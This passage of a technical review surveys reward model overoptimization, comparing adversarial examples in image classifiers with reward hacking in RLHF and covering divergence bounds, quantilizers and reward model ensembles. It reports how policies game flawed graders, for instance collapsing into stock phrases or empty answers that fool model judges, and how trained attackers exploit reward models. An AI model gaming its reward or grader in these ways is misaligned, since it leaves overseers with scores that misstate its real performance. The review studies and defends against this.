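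In these experiments, a program that knew the true transitions supplied the labels, whereas human labellers would make mistakes. Choosing questions by disagreement also misses errors that all three networks share. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the simulator's prediction accuracy, but did not train policies in the repaired simulators and compare their real returns. A maze simulator that predicts about 97% of transitions correctly may still contain a wall that the agent can walk through, and training a policy to find the shortest route would reward it for using that error.

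## Is an overrated answer the same thing as an adversarial example?

A policy trained in a learned simulator finds the simulator's errors as a side effect of maximizing reward. Researchers who study image classifiers have standard methods for deliberately finding a network's errors and training them away. How well these methods carry over to surrogates and reward models depends on how similar the errors of those models are to the errors of image classifiers.

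### Small changes to an image

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial example" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They took an image that a classifier labels correctly, picked a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change to the image that would make the classifier give it that label. Changes that people could hardly see, about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, were enough to make AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label photographs of other things as ostriches.

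The changes cause errors because an optimizer chooses them. When Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, a classifier still labelled half of them correctly. Adversarial changes about 16 times smaller brought accuracy to zero. Networks that weren't used to make these images also misclassify some of them. One small digit classifier misclassified 20% of the images built against another, but made no errors on digits with random noise somewhat stronger than the adversarial changes.

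*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial examples to networks behaving almost linearly. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m, and an attacker can change each value by at most ε. The best attack changes every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, which raises the score by εmn. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels has n = 196,608 values. If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the score rises by 13.8. Changing each value by the same amount in a random direction typically changes the score by εm√n, or 0.03. A model can therefore be robust to random errors in its input and still be badly wrong on inputs found by a search.

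### Training against the attack

Adversarial training adds the attack to the training procedure. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write it as a min-max problem:

min_θ E_(x,y) [ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights and L for its loss on an image whose correct label is y. S is the set of changes the attacker can make, such as those that change each pixel by at most ε. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the network on the attacked images. If the loss is small for every change in S, no attack within S can fool the network.

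Goodfellow and colleagues trained a digit classifier on images from a one-step version of the attack, which cut its error rate on adversarial images from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the rate at 86% or higher. Mądry and colleagues trained with an attack that takes many small steps. Under the strongest attacks they tried, their networks kept 89% accuracy on digits but only 46% on small colour photographs. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input very close to a real one that gets a wrong output.

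In the min-max formula, the label y stays the same no matter how the attacker changes the input. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to a labeller who copies labels from nearby points. The method needs no new human judgment, because a photograph of a panda still shows a panda after a change that nobody can see.

### Images built from scratch

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, dropped the requirement to stay near a real image. They evolved images by mutating them at random and keeping the changes that raised a classifier's confidence. Within 50 generations, this produced images that a digit classifier labeled as particular digits with 99.99% confidence, though they looked nothing like those digits. For a classifier of 1,000 kinds of object, evolved images made of regular patterns reached a median confidence of 88%. Gradient ascent from the average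 training image also produced mostly unrecognizable images with 99.99% confidence.

"Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" offers as its leading explanation that a classifier divides the whole space of possible images into regions, and the region for "starfish" can be far larger than the part that photographs of starfish occupy. The paper suggests that a model of how probable each image is could expose the images that fool the classifier. Conditioning by adaptive sampling later applied the same idea to designs.

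When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against the mean confidence of three different networks, the images still reached at least 90% for 231 of the 1,000 classes. They also tried adding the fooling images to the training data as a separate class, training a new network and attacking it again. On digits, 15 rounds of retraining did not help. On the object classifier, one round cut the median confidence from 88.1% to 11.7%, but only after they gave the new class about seven times as many images as any other. The retrained network also classified as fooling 45 of 70 generated images that people could recognize. It had partly learned to spot the generator's style, so its resistance may not extend to images made in another way.

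### The same search with and without a limit

The multi-step attack that Mądry and colleagues use repeats the update

x_{t+1} = Π(x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t)))

where Π moves the image back into the allowed set whenever a step leaves it. Gradient ascent on a surrogate makes the same update with the predicted score in place of L, and without Π or the sign. Both hold the network's weights fixed and change the input to push an output up. The sign makes every pixel move by the same amount, which is a detail. Without Π, though, the search can go anywhere, and it returns a fooling image or an overrated robot.

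Removing the limit also removes the assumption about the label. When a search moves from x to x′, the prediction changes by

f̂(x′) − f̂(x) = [f(x′) − f(x)] + [e(x′) − e(x)]

where f is the true score and e the model's error. Inside the attacker's allowed set, the first bracket is zero, so the whole change is error. For a design or an answer, the first bracket is the improvement that the search is meant to find, and nobody knows its size without a test. A defence that kept the prediction from rising at all would also keep the search from finding better designs.

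Small changes therefore do limited harm here. If a tiny change raises a design's predicted score without changing its true score, the user gets a design as good as the original, with an inflated prediction, and is worse off only if that design displaces a better one. In overoptimization, the true score falls as the search reaches worse answers.

Trabucco and colleagues, in the paper on conservative objective models, call overrated designs only "superficially similar" to adversarial examples. A simple bound supports their doubt that smoothing, a common defence for classifiers, works when the true score is jagged. Suppose the model's prediction changes by at most L̂ per unit of distance, and the true score by at most L. Then

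|e(x′) − e(x)| ≤ (L̂ + L) · ‖x′ − x‖

The true label is the same for every image in the allowed set, so L, the most the truth can change per unit of distance, is effectively zero, and flattening the network removes the error. But if a robot design's true score can change by 10 per unit of distance, even a flat surrogate can be off by 5 at a distance of half a unit. A flat surrogate also can't rank designs.

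Gao and colleagues, by contrast, call adversarial robustness a very closely related field and a source of methods against overoptimization. The disagreement is narrower than it sounds, because Trabucco and colleagues find overrated designs during training by attacking the current surrogate. They therefore accept that the same search exposes both overrated designs and adversarial examples, and doubt only that smoothing is the right repair. Larger models also helped in both fields. Mądry and colleagues needed much larger networks to resist attacks than to classify ordinary images, and optimizing against larger reward models reduced the true score less, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a gain in robustness.

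### Reward models and judges as targets

Alignment researchers expected attacks on learned rewards before language models made them common. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argued that an agent has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, because the agent gains from any flaw in the function. It proposes making the reward function an agent too, which would look for situations that the trained system rates highly and a human rates low. It also recommends adversarial training for learned rewards, but warns that this addresses only a subset of the problem. For example, a cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess can close its eyes, and making its vision more robust would not prevent that.

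*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that someone attacking an image classifier can set every pixel, whereas an agent has to bring about a situation in its environment that fools the reward model. This is less of an obstacle for language models, because the reward model reads their answers directly. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the policy already shows sometimes.

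*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, covers an experiment that planted flaws in a program that checked arithmetic answers. The flaws made the program accept wrong answers containing a certain word or phrase. With one flaw, the share of problems that the trained model solved fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. With another, it stalled at 64.3%. A flaw that worked only half the time did no such damage. The loss followed the extra reward that the phrase earned, multiplied by how often the untrained model already used it. For example, a phrase that adds 0.8 to the reward but appears in 0.1% of answers has a product of 0.0008, while one that adds 0.3 and appears in 10% has a product of 0.03. The second flaw is more dangerous in training even though it adds less reward, whereas someone crafting adversarial images would choose the flaw that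 adds the most.

Some graders are model judges, language models that decide whether an answer is correct, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi report how often judges accepted answers consisting only of a single symbol or a stock opening phrase. On average, o1 accepted 6.0% of them, GPT-4o 14.6%, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8% and Llama-3-70B 80.6%. Larger judges were not always safer. Judges that write out a verdict accepted simple meaningless patterns up to 78% of the time, whereas those that output a score directly resisted them. Their review excludes most preference reward models, so these rates are not estimates for those models.

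Policies do find such flaws in training. Against one susceptible judge, 94% of a model's answers turned into the same stock phrase. Against another, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Gupta and Joshi also describe process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Rephrasing the answers of a policy trained against one removed 43% of the reward it had gained, so much of the gain came from wording. Another process reward model withstood gradient attacks, but the policy still exploited it in training. Resistance to attacks that search near a given answer is evidently a poor guide to resistance against a policy that can change its answers altogether.

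Developers can train a judge to reject known tricks without making it much worse at judging. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a retrained 32-billion-parameter judge that resisted the meaningless answers. Its agreement with human verdicts was 0.87 on Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.90 for GPT-4o. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when two raters always agree. These results cover only the tricks in the evaluation, and a policy in training may come across others.

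### Adversarial training of reward models

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automate the search for new tricks. They train a language model as the attacker, using two reward models, the target R₁ and a second one, R₂. The attacker's reward for an answer y is

R₁(y) − λR₂(y), provided that R₁(y) is above the average for ordinary answers

with λ usually greater than 1. If R₁(y) is too low, the attacker gets a worse reward. It therefore learns to write answers that the target likes and the second model strongly dislikes. The researchers keep only answers on which the two models disagree far more than they do on ordinary ones.

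They first tested the attack in a copy of Gao and colleagues' set-up, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and 8-billion-parameter proxies. An attack passes the loose test if the proxy scores the attacker's answer above an ordinary one and the gold model scores it below. To pass the strict test, the answer must score above average on the proxy and at least 1.96 standard deviations below average on the gold model. The table shows success rates on prompts the attacker had not trained on.

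| Attack | Loose test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Trained attacker | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 18.8% | 0% |
| Changing the style of the text | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary training, continued for three times the best number of steps | 7.6% | 1.3% |

The synonym and style attacks follow the tradition of making small changes, and Bukharin and colleagues say they failed partly because they were designed for older, weaker models. They also have almost no chance of passing the strict test, because swapping a few synonyms hardly alters an answer's quality and so won't turn a decent answer into a terrible one. The last row is more informative about overoptimization. A policy trained far past its peak seldom wrote answers as bad as the attacker's, probably because its training rewarded a high score from one model and gave it no incentive to find answers on which two models disagree.

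The trained attacker also succeeded more than 80% of the time against three strong public reward models, the largest with 340 billion parameters. These models gave high scores to answers without punctuation and to answers with random text in the middle.

To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 comparisons to its training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than one of the attacker's. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies could train against the repaired reward models for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared.

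Nobody labels these comparisons, so the method assumes that the unfamiliar answer is bad, whereas adversarial training for images copies the label of the nearby original. Measurements on the 8-billion-parameter proxies support the assumption only for extreme cases. Disagreement between the two models correlated at −0.70 with the gold score among the attacker's answers, but at only −0.05 among ordinary answers, so moderate disagreement barely predicts quality. The method also misses any answer that both models overrate, because the attacker gets little reward for finding it.

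The attack failed after two rounds, which shows that one attacker, starting from an 8-billion-parameter language model, could not learn any further exploits. Nguyen and colleagues retrained digit classifiers 15 times against an evolutionary search that could draw any pattern of pixels, and the search kept fooling them. A more capable policy may likewise find overrated answers that the smaller attacker could not write.

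## Is it the same problem in every field, and when does staying close to the data solve it?

Surrogates, learned simulators, image classifiers and reward models all produce a score that a search can raise by moving away from the data. The table shows how the parts of the problem correspond across the four fields.

| | Offline MBO | Model-based reinforcement learning | Attacks on classifiers | RLHF |
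|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | a design | a policy | the pixels of an image | a policy, or the choice among n answers |
| Learned model | a surrogate for a test | a simulator of the environment | a classifier | a reward model |
| Data | designs and their test results | recorded actions and what followed | labelled images | comparisons of pairs of answers |
| Reference distribution | the designs in the dataset | the behaviour in the log | the images close to the original | the answers of the reference policy |
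| Fresh measurements during the search | no | yes, unless the agent has only a log | unnecessary, since the label stays the same | possible between rounds, at the price of human labels |

The reference distribution gives "close to the data" a precise meaning. Let p be this distribution and π the distribution of candidates after the search. Since f̂(x) = f(x) + e(x), the average gain in proxy score splits just as it did for a move between two candidates:

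E_π[f̂] − E_p[f̂] = (E_π[f] − E_p[f]) + (E_π[e] − E_p[e])

The bracket with f is real improvement, and the bracket with e is exploitation. If the learned model stays fixed, exploitation depends only on the model's errors under p and on how π differs from p. There are several ways to measure that difference, and each gives its own limit on exploitation.

### How much can a fixed error grow?

Suppose that the search makes no candidate more than 1/q times as likely as it was under p, so π(x) ≤ p(x)/q for every x. Let c(x) be a cost that is never negative, such as the amount by which the model overrates x. Then

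E_π[c] = Σ π(x) c(x) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(x) c(x) = E_p[c]/q

and the average cost grows at most 1/q-fold. A quantilizer is an agent built to meet this condition. It ranks the candidates in p by proxy score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, so a quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the best tenth. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI safety. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the announcement of her work, gives the example of an agent that tries to win money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

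For best-of-n, the factor is n, because an answer can win only if at least one of the n draws produces it, and the chance of that is at most n times the answer's probability under the reference policy. In the first section's worked example, one answer in 1,000 has an error of 10, which adds 0.01 to the average error under the reference policy. With n = 100, that contribution can grow to at most 1. It grows to 0.95, because a flawed answer wins 9.5% of the time.

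Quantilizers achieve the highest average score for a given limit on how much expected harm can increase over the base distribution. If scores are normally distributed, the top 1% average 2.67 standard deviations above the mean, while best-of-100 averages 2.51, and both can increase expected harm by at most a factor of 100.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives a lower bound on the average true score of a quantilizer, which samples from the top fraction q of a distribution p as ranked by the proxy. If p consists of human demonstrations and the proxy omits a penalty that averages at most k over them, the quantilizer's average true score is at least its average proxy score minus k/q. For example, suppose the demonstrations average 5 on the proxy and k is 0.2. If the best tenth average 8, the guarantee for q = 0.1 is 8 − 2 = 6, compared with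 4.8 for imitating all the demonstrations. If the best hundredth average 10, the guarantee for q = 0.01 is 10 − 20 = −10. When the designer knows only k about the penalty, no strategy has a better worst case than a quantilizer with the best q.

The guarantee requires that nothing be much better than its proxy score indicates. Suppose that half the demonstrations have a hidden cost of 10 and the other half a hidden benefit of 10. The average hidden cost is zero, but if the costly half have the higher proxy scores, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks only from that half. Carey proves that when hidden costs and benefits are both unlimited, imitating the demonstrations is the only strategy with any guarantee.

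Carey also tried quantilizers on three control tasks with deliberately bad proxies, such as rewarding a hopping robot for leaning forward. Agents trained to maximize the proxy earned high proxy scores and low true scores on all three, and the quantilizers did better. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation on two tasks and clearly better only on the hopper, with q = 0.01. The guarantee applied only to a pinball game, where imitation did better. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1% is about four games, which is very little to learn from.

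A KL budget gives a different limit, for errors with thin tails. Errors are sub-Gaussian with scale σ if their tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Formally, log E_p[exp(t(e − ē))] ≤ t²σ²/2 for every t, where ē is the average error under p. A standard inequality says that E_π[g] ≤ KL(π ‖ p) + log E_p[exp(g)] for any function g. Setting g = t(e − ē) and dividing by t gives, for a budget of K nats,

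E_π[e] − E_p[e] ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With σ = 1, a budget of 2 nats allows at most 2 points of exploitation, and 8 nats allow at most 4. Aouad and colleagues use the same step to bound the gain in true score, so a tighter budget lowers the limits on real improvement and exploitation by the same factor. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a stronger KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve.

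Chi-squared divergence measures the distance between π and p by the average squared change in probability:

χ²(π ‖ p) = E_p[(π(x)/p(x) − 1)²]

Exploitation equals E_p[(π/p − 1)(e − ē)], and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits such an average of products:

E_π[e] − E_p[e] ≤ √(χ²(π ‖ p) · Var_p(e))

If the error variance is 1 and the chi-squared divergence is 4, exploitation is at most 2 points. The divergence is 1/q − 1 for a quantilizer and (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) for best-of-n, which is about 49 for n = 100. This limit on exploitation depends on the variance of the errors but not on the shape of their tails.

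The next table applies all three limits to both errors from the first section's example, the normal noise with standard deviation 1 and the rare flaw.

| Error | n | Density-ratio limit | KL limit | Chi-squared limit | Actual exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 100 | 40 | 2.7 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Noise | 1,000 | 399 | 3.4 | 22 | 2.3 |
| Rare flaw | 100 | 1.0 | 7.2 | 2.2 | 0.95 |
| Rare flaw | 1,000 | 10 | 9.2 | 7.1 | 6.3 |

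For noise, the KL limit is close to the true value and the density-ratio limit is useless. For the rare flaw at n = 100, the density-ratio limit is nearly exact and the KL limit is far too loose.

The KL limit is also easy to misapply. The flaw's errors have a standard deviation of only 0.32, but their tail is so lopsided that σ has to be 2.69. Using 0.32 would give a limit of 1.1 on exploitation at n = 1,000, when the actual value is 6.3. The variance is also hard to estimate, because the estimate is zero if the test set contains no flawed answers.

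### When a small KL divergence is no protection

The KL limit fails altogether when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high proxy score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. It does so by behaving like the reference policy nearly all the time and very occasionally producing an answer whose proxy score has an enormous error.

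Suppose the reward model's error on an answer from the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for t of at least 1. The standard deviation is then 0.87. Errors above 1,000 occur once in a billion answers and average 1,500. A policy that produces such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise matches the reference policy, raises the average error by about 15 with a KL divergence of only 0.15 nats. If the errors were normal with the same standard deviation, a KL divergence of 0.15 nats could raise the average by at most 0.48. If instead one of the policy's answers in 100,000 has an error above a million, the average error still rises by about 15, and the KL divergence falls to 0.0003 nats. The true score hardly changes, because the policy is almost the same as the reference policy.

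Chi-squared divergence does reflect the change. It is 100,000 for the policy that exploits errors above 1,000, and capping it at 1 would have limited the gain to 0.87. But if the chance of an error above t were 1/t² instead, the variance would be infinite and the cap would not bound the gain.

Kwa and colleagues extend the result to language models and to a search that accepts only candidates with a proxy score above some threshold. If the errors are independent of the true score and have a sufficiently heavy tail, raising the threshold eventually brings the average true score back to where it started. If the tails are thin enough, the average true score grows without limit.

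These theorems show that harmful policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think an ordinary KL penalty is more likely to let both reward and divergence grow. They worry more about holding the divergence at a fixed target, as some RLHF systems do. At the target, making a rare exploit more extreme raises the proxy score with less added divergence than improving ordinary answers does. Limiting the reward to a fixed range prevents this but can introduce another error. A trading agent with clipped rewards, for example, can receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

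Kwa and colleagues also used two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens each. The larger model also scored 16,000 texts from a chat model. The smaller model's scores looked roughly normally distributed, as did the larger model's scores for the chat model's texts. An outlier made the distribution of the larger model's scores for random tokens ambiguous.

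These samples are too small to catch what happens once in a billion answers, so they also ran a gradient-guided search for high-scoring token sequences. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of −0.33, and its log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340. Producing it 1% of the time would raise the average score by 0.026 and require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model. With the same KL divergence, best-of-n could choose among about 1.7 million answers.

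This is fairly good evidence that neither model has an exploit of the kind in the theorem. It is not conclusive, because the search covered a tiny part of more than 10^2000 possible sequences. The search also measured the scores rather than the errors, and Kwa and colleagues infer from the scores' thin tails that the errors probably have thin tails too.

Thin tails alone do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw the true score fall. Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to errors that depend on the true score. In their example, the true score V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with standard deviation 2 if V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The average error is zero at every true score, and the tails are thin. But an answer can reach a very high proxy score t either by being that good, with a likelihood of roughly exp(−t²/2), or by being mediocre with a large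 error, with a likelihood of roughly exp(−t²/8). For t = 6, the second likelihood is about 700,000 times the first. Raising the proxy score required for selection therefore makes it more likely that the selected answers are mediocre ones, whose average true score is zero.

The KL limit still holds in this example because it doesn't require errors to be independent of the true score. It limits how much the proxy score can mislead, but doesn't guarantee that the true score improves.

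### Measuring distance over whole runs

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that developers should penalize chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. They define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward over the situations and actions of the reference policy, which they call the base policy. They define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimized for the proxy has a lower true score than the base policy. This is a stricter test than overoptimization. In the rare-flaw example, best-of-100 is past the peak but does not yet count as reward hacking.

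Their guarantee follows from the chi-squared limit. Rescale both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy, and let r be their correlation. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder with variance 1 − r². Applying the limit to the remainder gives

true gain ≥ (1/r) · [proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)]

A developer can estimate r from the base policy's behaviour and check whether the right-hand side is above zero. In the noise-only example, r is 0.71. For best-of-4, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 0.32 standard deviations, and the actual gain is 0.73. From n = 13 on, it guarantees no gain, although the true score keeps rising. The formula is safe but cautious, so a developer who followed it strictly would give up much of the available improvement.

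Chi-squared divergence penalizes a policy much more than KL divergence does for making rare answers common. If a policy makes an answer 148 times as likely as before, the KL penalty is about 5, the natural logarithm of 148, while the chi-squared penalty is about 148. Laidlaw and colleagues expect the larger penalty to keep language models from drifting into nonsensical text.

RLHF penalizes the policy for acting differently from the base policy in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue for comparing the two policies' occupancy measures instead. An occupancy measure is the share of time that a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less. One of their tasks is to dose insulin for simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy that gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the base policy at every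 step always takes similar actions, but the patient's glucose can still drift far outside the healthy range. They prove that in such problems, almost every penalty based only on actions fails to guarantee an improvement.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better. The proxy in the traffic task was average speed, and policies without a penalty raised it by blocking highway on-ramps.

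| Task | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on occupancy | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a small grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
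| RLHF | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | as for actions | as for actions |

The insulin results strongly support measuring occupancy, since penalties on actions left the policy no better than the base policy. The choice between KL and chi-squared matters much less in most rows. In RLHF the difference is 0.13, while the standard deviation across KL runs is 0.27. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each penalty at its best strength, which they could identify only because they knew the true reward. They found that chi-squared penalties worked over a wider range of strengths, which would help a developer who has to guess the strength.

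### What does not carry over between fields

Reward models learn from comparisons, which determine neither the zero nor the scale of their scores. In the usual model of labelling, the chance that a labeller prefers one answer depends on the difference between the two scores divided by a noise level. Adding a constant to every score, or doubling both the scores and the noise, therefore leaves that chance unchanged. A guarantee like that of conservative objective models, that predictions are on average no higher than true scores, has no meaning until the predicted and true scores share a zero, such as the reference policy's average score for each prompt. Taking the lowest score in an ensemble also requires a common zero. If one reward model scores every answer 3 points lower than the others do, the lowest score always comes from that model, and the ensemble is no more cautious than a single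 model.

Staying close to the reference works better when the reference is strong. In RLHF the reference policy is already good, whereas the designs in an offline MBO dataset are often poor and the purpose of the search is to beat the best of them. In Laidlaw and colleagues' RLHF experiment, the best penalty improved the true score by 0.57 over the base policy, while training with no penalty lowered it by 7.2. Theorems on pessimism in reinforcement learning, which give stronger guarantees when the logs come from an expert, support this. A strong reference also leaves a conservative method in RLHF less room to show a gain.

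In offline MBO, staying close to the data means staying close to the designs the surrogate learned from. In RLHF, "close" usually means close to the reference policy's answers, which can differ from the answers in the comparison data that the reward model learned from. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, collected the answers that policies wrote during training. They counted an answer as supported if every token in it was one that a model of the comparison data might have written at that point. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model 75.91% of the time on pairs of supported answers, but only 58.10% of the time on unsupported answers, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

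A KL penalty measures distance from the reference policy, so it doesn't depend on where the reward model's training data lie. It can restrict the policy in regions where the reward model is reliable and allow large changes where it is unreliable. Dai and colleagues took their notion of support from offline reinforcement learning, where the same logged data serve as the reference for the policy and as training data for the learned model.

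Human labels can also be systematically wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues distinguish their problem from offline reinforcement learning, which suffers from missing data, because their proxies are wrong even where data are plentiful. If labellers tend to prefer confident answers, including wrong ones, a reward model learns this preference accurately, and every member of an ensemble agrees on it. A method that relies on the reward model wherever data are dense will then rely on it for confident wrong answers too.

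A policy can also exploit such errors without moving far from the reference policy. If 10% of the reference policy's answers have the flaw, a policy that always produces it is log 10 = 2.3 nats away. The distance is 0.7 nats if half of the answers have the flaw and 6.9 nats if one in 1,000 does. A KL limit that stops a policy from always producing the rare flaw can therefore still let it always produce the common one. The three limits on exploitation do apply to systematic errors, but to use them a developer has to know the size of the errors, which the labels don't show. An offline MBO dataset can contain biased measurements too, but a robot's log records what actually happened after each action.

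Errors compound over steps only in sequential problems, which is why MOPO's theory penalizes each step's error so heavily. A chatbot answering a single prompt makes, in effect, one choice. It writes the answer token by token, but adding a token to a text has a known result, so there is no simulator to get wrong. In that case occupancy measures and action distributions coincide, so the last row of the table has no separate results for them. A penalty calibrated for robots would be far too severe for a chatbot. Language models that use tools or hold long conversations lose this advantage, and Laidlaw and colleagues expect the choice between the two distances to matter for them.

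Finally, RLHF developers can collect new labels. Within a round of training, the reward model usually stays fixed and the problem resembles offline MBO. Between rounds, new comparisons make the current policy the reference distribution, so the reward model's errors there can be measured again. Developers can also have people check the answers that best-of-n selects, an audit that Ma and Zhao recommend and that strict offline MBO rules out. New labels help most with errors that come from missing data. If labellers overrate confident wrong answers, their comparisons of the new policy's answers will contain the same mistake, and the next reward model will learn it from more examples.

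## Do conservative methods prevent reward model overoptimization?

Developers who cannot keep collecting new comparisons can still make the reward model's scores more conservative. They can lower the score where several reward models disagree, or choose the policy with the best worst-case score across the reward models that fit the comparisons. They can also penalize answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. Researchers have tried all of these methods on language models since 2023, and the results depend heavily on the kind of mistake the reward model makes.

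### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on the same comparisons and tried three ways of combining their scores. The first two are the mean and the minimum, which Trabucco and colleagues tried on designs. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, much as MOPO lowers the reward where its simulators' predictions are uncertain. The table shows all three applied to invented scores, with a variance weight of 0.5.

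| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Bad, and one model overrates it | 4.0, 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Bad, and all five overrate it | 3.0, 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.0 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one because of a single inflated score, but the two conservative rules do not. All three rules rank the last answer first. The variance rule also depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance, so a penalty weight that works for one set of reward models may not work for another.

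The experiment copied Gao and colleagues' set-up with open models. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, supplied the gold score. The policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Human labellers agree with one another only about 60 to 75% of the time, so in one version Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels. The five members of an ensemble trained on the same data, including the flipped labels, and differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer and the order of the data.

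Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats, with proxies of 44 million parameters. Under the minimum and the variance rule, the gold score never fell in this range. Under the mean, it fell only with noisy labels. At the largest n, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. Where a single reward model's gold score had peaked at a smaller n, the developer could have avoided part of this gap by drawing fewer answers.

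PPO moved the policy much further, to a KL divergence of 150 in some runs, and the conservative rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, prevented it without notably lowering the gold score. With a single reward model and noisy labels, preventing overoptimization required a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered the final gold score considerably. Combining the conservative rules with a KL penalty therefore works better than using the penalty alone. However, Coste and colleagues chose each method's penalty by its final gold score, which developers do not have.

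Ensembles also helped at every proxy size and amount of training data tested, even when the proxy was nearly as large as the policy. Their advantage therefore seems to add to the benefit that Gao and colleagues found from larger reward models. Fine-tuning five copies of a pretrained model also takes much less compute than pretraining a larger one.

### Errors that every member shares

Random label flips are easier for an ensemble to handle because they don't push all its members towards the same mistake, as human judgments may well do. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) used human-labelled data and examined how much an ensemble's members actually differ.

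Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained the language model T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters), with different starting weights and a different sample of text each time. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks: summarizing Reddit posts, answering as a helpful assistant, and summarizing news without contradicting it. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. From these they could build a *finetune ensemble*, whose five members share one pretrained model, and a *pretrain ensemble*, whose members each come from a different pretrained model.

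The 25 models performed similarly on held-out data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time. Reward models that shared pretraining with the model that picked an answer rated that answer higher than the other models did. They had inherited some of the same errors, so disagreement within a finetune ensemble, whose members share pretraining, is less likely to reveal those errors.

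The ensembles improved modestly on single models. A larger T5 reward model judged the best-of-n summaries against those of the reference policy. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3% of the time on average, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 90% for a pretrain ensemble, both using the mean to combine scores. The choice of combining rule mattered little. The mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum was the worst overall, although cautious rules did slightly better for small reward models on Reddit summaries. This differs from Coste and colleagues' result with noisy labels, where the mean was the only rule that led to overoptimization.

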